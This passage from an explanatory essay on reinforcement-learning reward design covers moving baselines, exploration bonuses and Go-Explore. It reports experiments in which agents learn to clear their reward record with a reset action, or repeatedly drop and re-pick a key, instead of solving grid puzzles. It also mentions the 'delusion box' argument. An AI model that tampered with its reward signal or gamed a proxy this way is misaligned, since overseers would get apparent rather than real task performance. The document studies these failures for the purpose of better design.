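A slower baseline weakens the ratchet effect, but it weakens the repetition discount by exactly as much. If the baseline starts at 0, an agent that repeats one result forever receives $w$ times what it would receive under the plain reward. So $w$ is both the fraction of its reward that a repeated result keeps and the fraction of its incentive that an extra unit of effort keeps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.001$, $w$ is about 0.91. Multiplying all rewards by $1/w$ restores the full incentive for effort, but it also makes repetition as rewarding as it is under the plain reward.

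Delaying the baseline has a similar drawback. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, adding each result to the baseline 100 attempts late raises the weight from 0.09 to about 0.67. But with this delay, which resembles the Soviet planners' five-year lag, the reward for a newly found exploit doesn't start to fall until roughly 100 attempts later.

A designer can also base the standard on other agents' results. IESE Insight, a business school publication, recommends that managers do something similar by basing targets on results from other branches or competitors. If the baseline follows the average result of ten agents, one agent's extra unit moves it only a tenth as far, and the weight rises from 0.09 to about 0.91. But if only one agent has found an exploit, it then keeps about 91 percent of the reward for repeating it. The incentive to hold back also returns if the agents coordinate, as the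 envelope workers did after talking, or if the designer trains them to maximise their combined reward. One agent's good result then lowers the rewards of all ten, which brings the weight back to 0.09.

The remaining option is to make the agent short-sighted. At $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the weight is 0.91, but a reward ten steps away counts for only about 0.1 percent as much as an immediate one, so the agent would be useless for most long tasks. A less drastic version keeps the standard fixed during each task and trains the agent to maximize reward only within that task. *Ranked Reward* did roughly this by comparing each packing score with a threshold based on earlier scores. The agent can then plan within a task and has no reason to keep the next standard low.

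With a simple moving baseline, however, an agent that ignores the future has no reason to hold back or to avoid repetition. The current baseline lowers the reward for every option by the same amount, so if circling the lagoon scores higher than racing, the agent will keep circling.

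## Agents that alter or forget the history their pay depends on

Under a moving baseline, an agent can keep the baseline low by holding back effort. If it can change the stored baseline directly, it can lower it without holding back. Any repetition discount may have this weakness, because it depends on a record of past achievements that a plain reward doesn't use.

In the invented boat race, 100 circuits of the lagoon earned 3,000 points under a plain reward but only 30 under a best-so-far reward. If the boat could reset its stored record to zero after each circuit, the best-so-far reward would also total 3,000. Even if each reset took as long as a circuit, the boat would have time for 50 circuits and earn 1,500, far more than the 200 points for finishing the race.

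Self-delusion is an older name for a similar problem. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent trained on rewards would use a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations, to receive the highest reward at every step. An agent that values only observations it considered improbable would not use the box consistently, presumably because it can predict whatever it writes itself. A repetition discount lacks this protection, because an agent can make an old result count as new by clearing the record.

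A designer could subtract any fall in the record from the agent's reward. Erasing a record of 30 would then lose the agent 30, exactly what it would gain from the next circuit. *Satisfied, Not Solving*, by Chase Metoyer, uses a homeostatic reward with a similar safeguard built in, so it tests whether an erasable history causes trouble even when erasing it repeatedly brings no net gain.

### A reward with a reset button

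The experiments use two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, and faster solutions earn more.

The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1, starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount $g$ per step. Picking up the key or opening the door empties the matching need, and a new view lowers its need by 0.1. The reward is the resulting fall in drive:

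$$r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}),\qquad D(h)=\sum_k h_k^2.$$

The needs act as a crude achievement history. Picking up the key for the first time cuts a need from about 0.5 to 0 and earns the agent about 0.25. If the agent drops the key and immediately picks it up again, it earns almost nothing, because the need has had no time to grow back.

Over an episode of $T$ steps with a time discount $\gamma$, these rewards add up to

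$$D_0-\gamma^{T-1}D_T-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^{t}\big)D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the drive after $t$ steps. Neither the drive nor the bracket is ever negative, so the subtracted terms can only lower the total. No policy can earn more from its needs than the starting drive, which is $3\times0.5^2=0.75$.

Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that sets all three needs to zero. Using this action at the first step earns the full 0.75. Using it again earns nothing until the needs have grown, and the agent loses at least as much reward from that growth as it gains from the next reset, so the cap of 0.75 still holds.

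An agent that never solves the puzzle can earn at most 0.75 in total. On each of 200 sampled layouts per puzzle, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, solved the puzzle and earned at least 1.46, so the best policy under this reward solves the puzzle. In a simplified grid with slowly growing needs, using the reset was worth only 0.012 more than ignoring it.

### What the agents learned

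Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for 2 million steps per run. Some runs used *normalisation*, which rescales the training signal within each small batch of data.

| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Runs solved with reset | Runs solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
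| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset action solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

An agent acting at random would press the button on about 14 percent of steps. In DoorKey, the trained agents typically pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 percent when they grew faster, so they had not simply learned to press it constantly. Their other behaviour stayed close to random. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. When Metoyer replayed these agents on the sampled layouts, they earned 93 to 96 percent of the 0.75 cap, less than half of what a route that solved the task would have earned.

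This is a serious problem for the argument that capping the reward from an exploit protects the task. That argument relies on comparing what different policies earn. Here, solving the puzzle earns about twice as much as any alternative, so the cap removed the incentive to neglect the task, but a standard learner still failed to learn it.

With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well cut it to 1, which was worse than the task reward alone. A penalty for each press of the reset could undo this drop.

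| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, so a penalty of 0.01 was slightly too low to remove the incentive. With a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the puzzle, although the agents learned more slowly than those without the reset.

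Some agents exploited their needs without any reset, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. In DoorKey with normalisation on, no agent did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Doing this lost them reward. At a still faster growth rate, such agents earned between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, repeated pick-ups appeared early in training, but almost every agent stopped making them.

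A record of past events did limit how much an agent could collect. When every event earned a constant bonus, agents in all 20 runs picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned 77 from the bonus.

### Failed predictions and a possible explanation

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One was that a cost of 0.1 would be too low, with only 3 of 20 runs solving DoorKey. Another was that repeated pick-ups would persist in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate, but they persisted in none. Metoyer also expected growing needs to create a sense of urgency and speed up learning. Agents with growing needs first solved DoorKey after a median of 311,832 steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs never grew back, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

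Metoyer's most informative failed prediction was that at least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had. The reset seems to have kept most agents from learning the task at all, rather than drawing them away from something they already knew.

Metoyer suggests a reason but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75, so what it can still learn from the needs is mostly when to press. These frequent small rewards may also weaken the effect of the rare reward for reaching the goal, because normalisation scales the training signal to whatever is common in the batch. Turning normalisation off could not settle this, because without it, even agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey.

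The results come from two puzzles and one learning method with nearly fixed settings. One untested setting controls how strongly training rewards randomness, which could matter a lot because the agents stayed so close to random. The reset was always available and usually carried no penalty. Metoyer did not test a novelty bonus with a memory that the agent can clear, which would be closer to a count discount.

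A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tested whether a computer search could find a safer reward. Metoyer's program searched over needs tied to four events, trained agents on two puzzles and selected a reward that helped them learn. With that reward, agents solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs without a reset and 4 of 20 with one. The search did not include a reset, so it could not favour rewards that resisted resets.

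The selected reward also did worse on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used. Agents solved it in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 with a hand-designed reward. The selected reward was given only for the first door an agent opened or closed, or the first box it opened. The agent has to open one door to get the key and another to reach the target, so it may have already received this reward before reaching the locked door. Metoyer offers this as an untested explanation. The hand-designed reward also had an advantage because it counted only the key and the locked door.

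### Forgetting the way back

A reward that runs out too early can cause problems even if nobody tampers with the record. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a novelty bonus as "a consumable resource" and uses the term *detachment* for a problem that can occur when an agent consumes it.

Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes and earns a bonus for each new place it visits. It explores half of the western maze, then happens to enter the eastern maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers bonuses, but the agent no longer earns any along the path to it. By then the agent may also have forgotten how to follow that path, because neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new ones, but the record of visits still marks the path as explored.

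Slowly restoring the bonus may not help, because the agent could abandon one maze for the other again. *BeBold* (2020) reports a similar pattern in a test with four corridors, where agents with count-based bonuses concentrated on only two. The paper's bonus, which is larger when the agent moves from a familiar place to a less familiar one, spread exploration more evenly.

An agent can also forget its history. Novelty bonuses based on prediction error, such as RND, rely on a network's memory rather than explicit counts. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) points out that these bonuses work only if the network remembers the places the agent has visited. If it forgets a place, returning there earns a bonus again. To prevent this, the paper proposes training separate networks on separate parts of the environment.

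Forgetting can also be a useful signal. In *CURIOUS* (2018), an agent tracks its competence at several skills and uses learning progress to decide what to practise. When it forgot a skill it had mastered, the measured progress for that skill rose and the agent practised it again.

### Storing places and returning to them

Go-Explore, proposed by Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and how it got there. The program picks a place from the archive, returns the agent to it and explores from there, usually with random actions. It adds any new places to the archive, along with better routes to old ones. To keep the archive manageable, it groups similar game screens. One version does this by shrinking each screen to an 11×8 grid of grey squares.

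Returning before exploring also addresses a problem the researchers call *derailment*. Many agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, which can stop them from retracing a difficult route. An agent that acts at random on 5 percent of steps has only about a 0.6 percent chance of completing a 100-step route without a random action. Go-Explore avoids this in simulated environments by restoring a saved simulator state. A second phase then trains an agent to follow the best routes reliably when the game includes some randomness.

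*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) tested the method on two Atari games where most earlier agents had failed. Montezuma's Revenge can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards, and Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
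| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, given the agent's location and other game details | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| As above, but returning without restoring saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The last row shows that the method can work without saved simulator states, but with much lower scores. In that version, a trained policy guides the agent back to the chosen place.

The team also simulated a robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore produced policies that succeeded in 99 percent of trials. An agent with a count-based bonus grouped states in the same way but never earned the task reward in a billion frames. This comparison does not isolate the effect of detachment. The researchers blame the count-based agent's failure mainly on derailment, because in 18 of 20 runs the agent touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it.

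### Emptying the record after every game

Another remedy is to clear the record of visits at the start of every episode. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) does this and gives the example of an agent that explores a hallway before it has found the key needed there. If the hallway counts as new only once in all of training, the agent has no reason to return with the key. Clearing the record makes the hallway worth exploring again in the next episode.

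*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) combines a short memory with a long one. The short memory is emptied at the start of each episode. It gives a bonus of roughly $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ estimates how often the agent has been in similar situations during that episode. The long memory multiplies this bonus by up to 5 for situations that are new across all of training, and the multiplier falls to 1 as they become familiar. The agent therefore earns a bonus in every episode for taking the path to an unexplored area, however often it has taken that path before.

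Because this bonus never disappears, it can distract the agent from the game. To deal with this, the researchers train 32 related policies that weight the bonus differently, and use the one with zero weight to play for points. In Pong, where the highest possible score is 21, a single policy with the bonus scored −9.4, while the zero-weight policy from the full set scored 19.6.

The full method scored 8,400 on Pitfall, where earlier agents without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features had scored nothing. It scored 10,400 on Montezuma's Revenge, slightly below the best earlier result. These tests used easier conditions than Go-Explore's, so the scores are not directly comparable. The bonus helped where rewards were rare, but it didn't improve typical performance. Over all 57 Atari games, the method's median score was 1,354 percent of human performance, compared with 1,452 percent for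 the agent it was built on.

### Keeping the record out of reach

The simplest protection against tampering is to give the agent no action that changes the record. The training program can store the counts or the best score and let the agent read them, as Barrett and colleagues did in their network-cutting experiments. Metoyer's runs without the reset in effect tested this design, and the agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 cases. A penalty for each button press also worked, but a designer who can recognise every press could usually remove the button instead.

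Letting the agent read the record also keeps its reward predictable. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) notes that visit counts are the only part of a count-based bonus that changes during training.

A simpler history may also be enough. In DoorKey without the reset, agents found a solution in all 20 runs when the reward counted each event only once per episode. Agents with growing needs did not learn measurably faster than agents whose needs stayed empty. The choice of which events to reward seems to have been the most useful part of Metoyer's reward. When only the need for new views remained, agents solved DoorKey in at most 11 of 20 runs, compared with 17 of 20 with an ordinary novelty bonus.

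A protected record does not prevent detachment, though. In the two-maze example, the record is accurate and the agent can't alter it, but the path back still earns nothing. Clearing the record every episode solves that problem but restores the reward for old exploits. If a boat could also end a race early, and its training added up rewards across races, ending the race would work like Metoyer's reset.

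Go-Explore avoids this conflict because the training program holds the archive and uses it to choose where to explore, not to set the reward. This protects the search for new places but does not correct a bad proxy. When two routes lead to the same place, the archive keeps the one with the higher score, which in CoastRunners could be the one with a few extra circuits of the lagoon.
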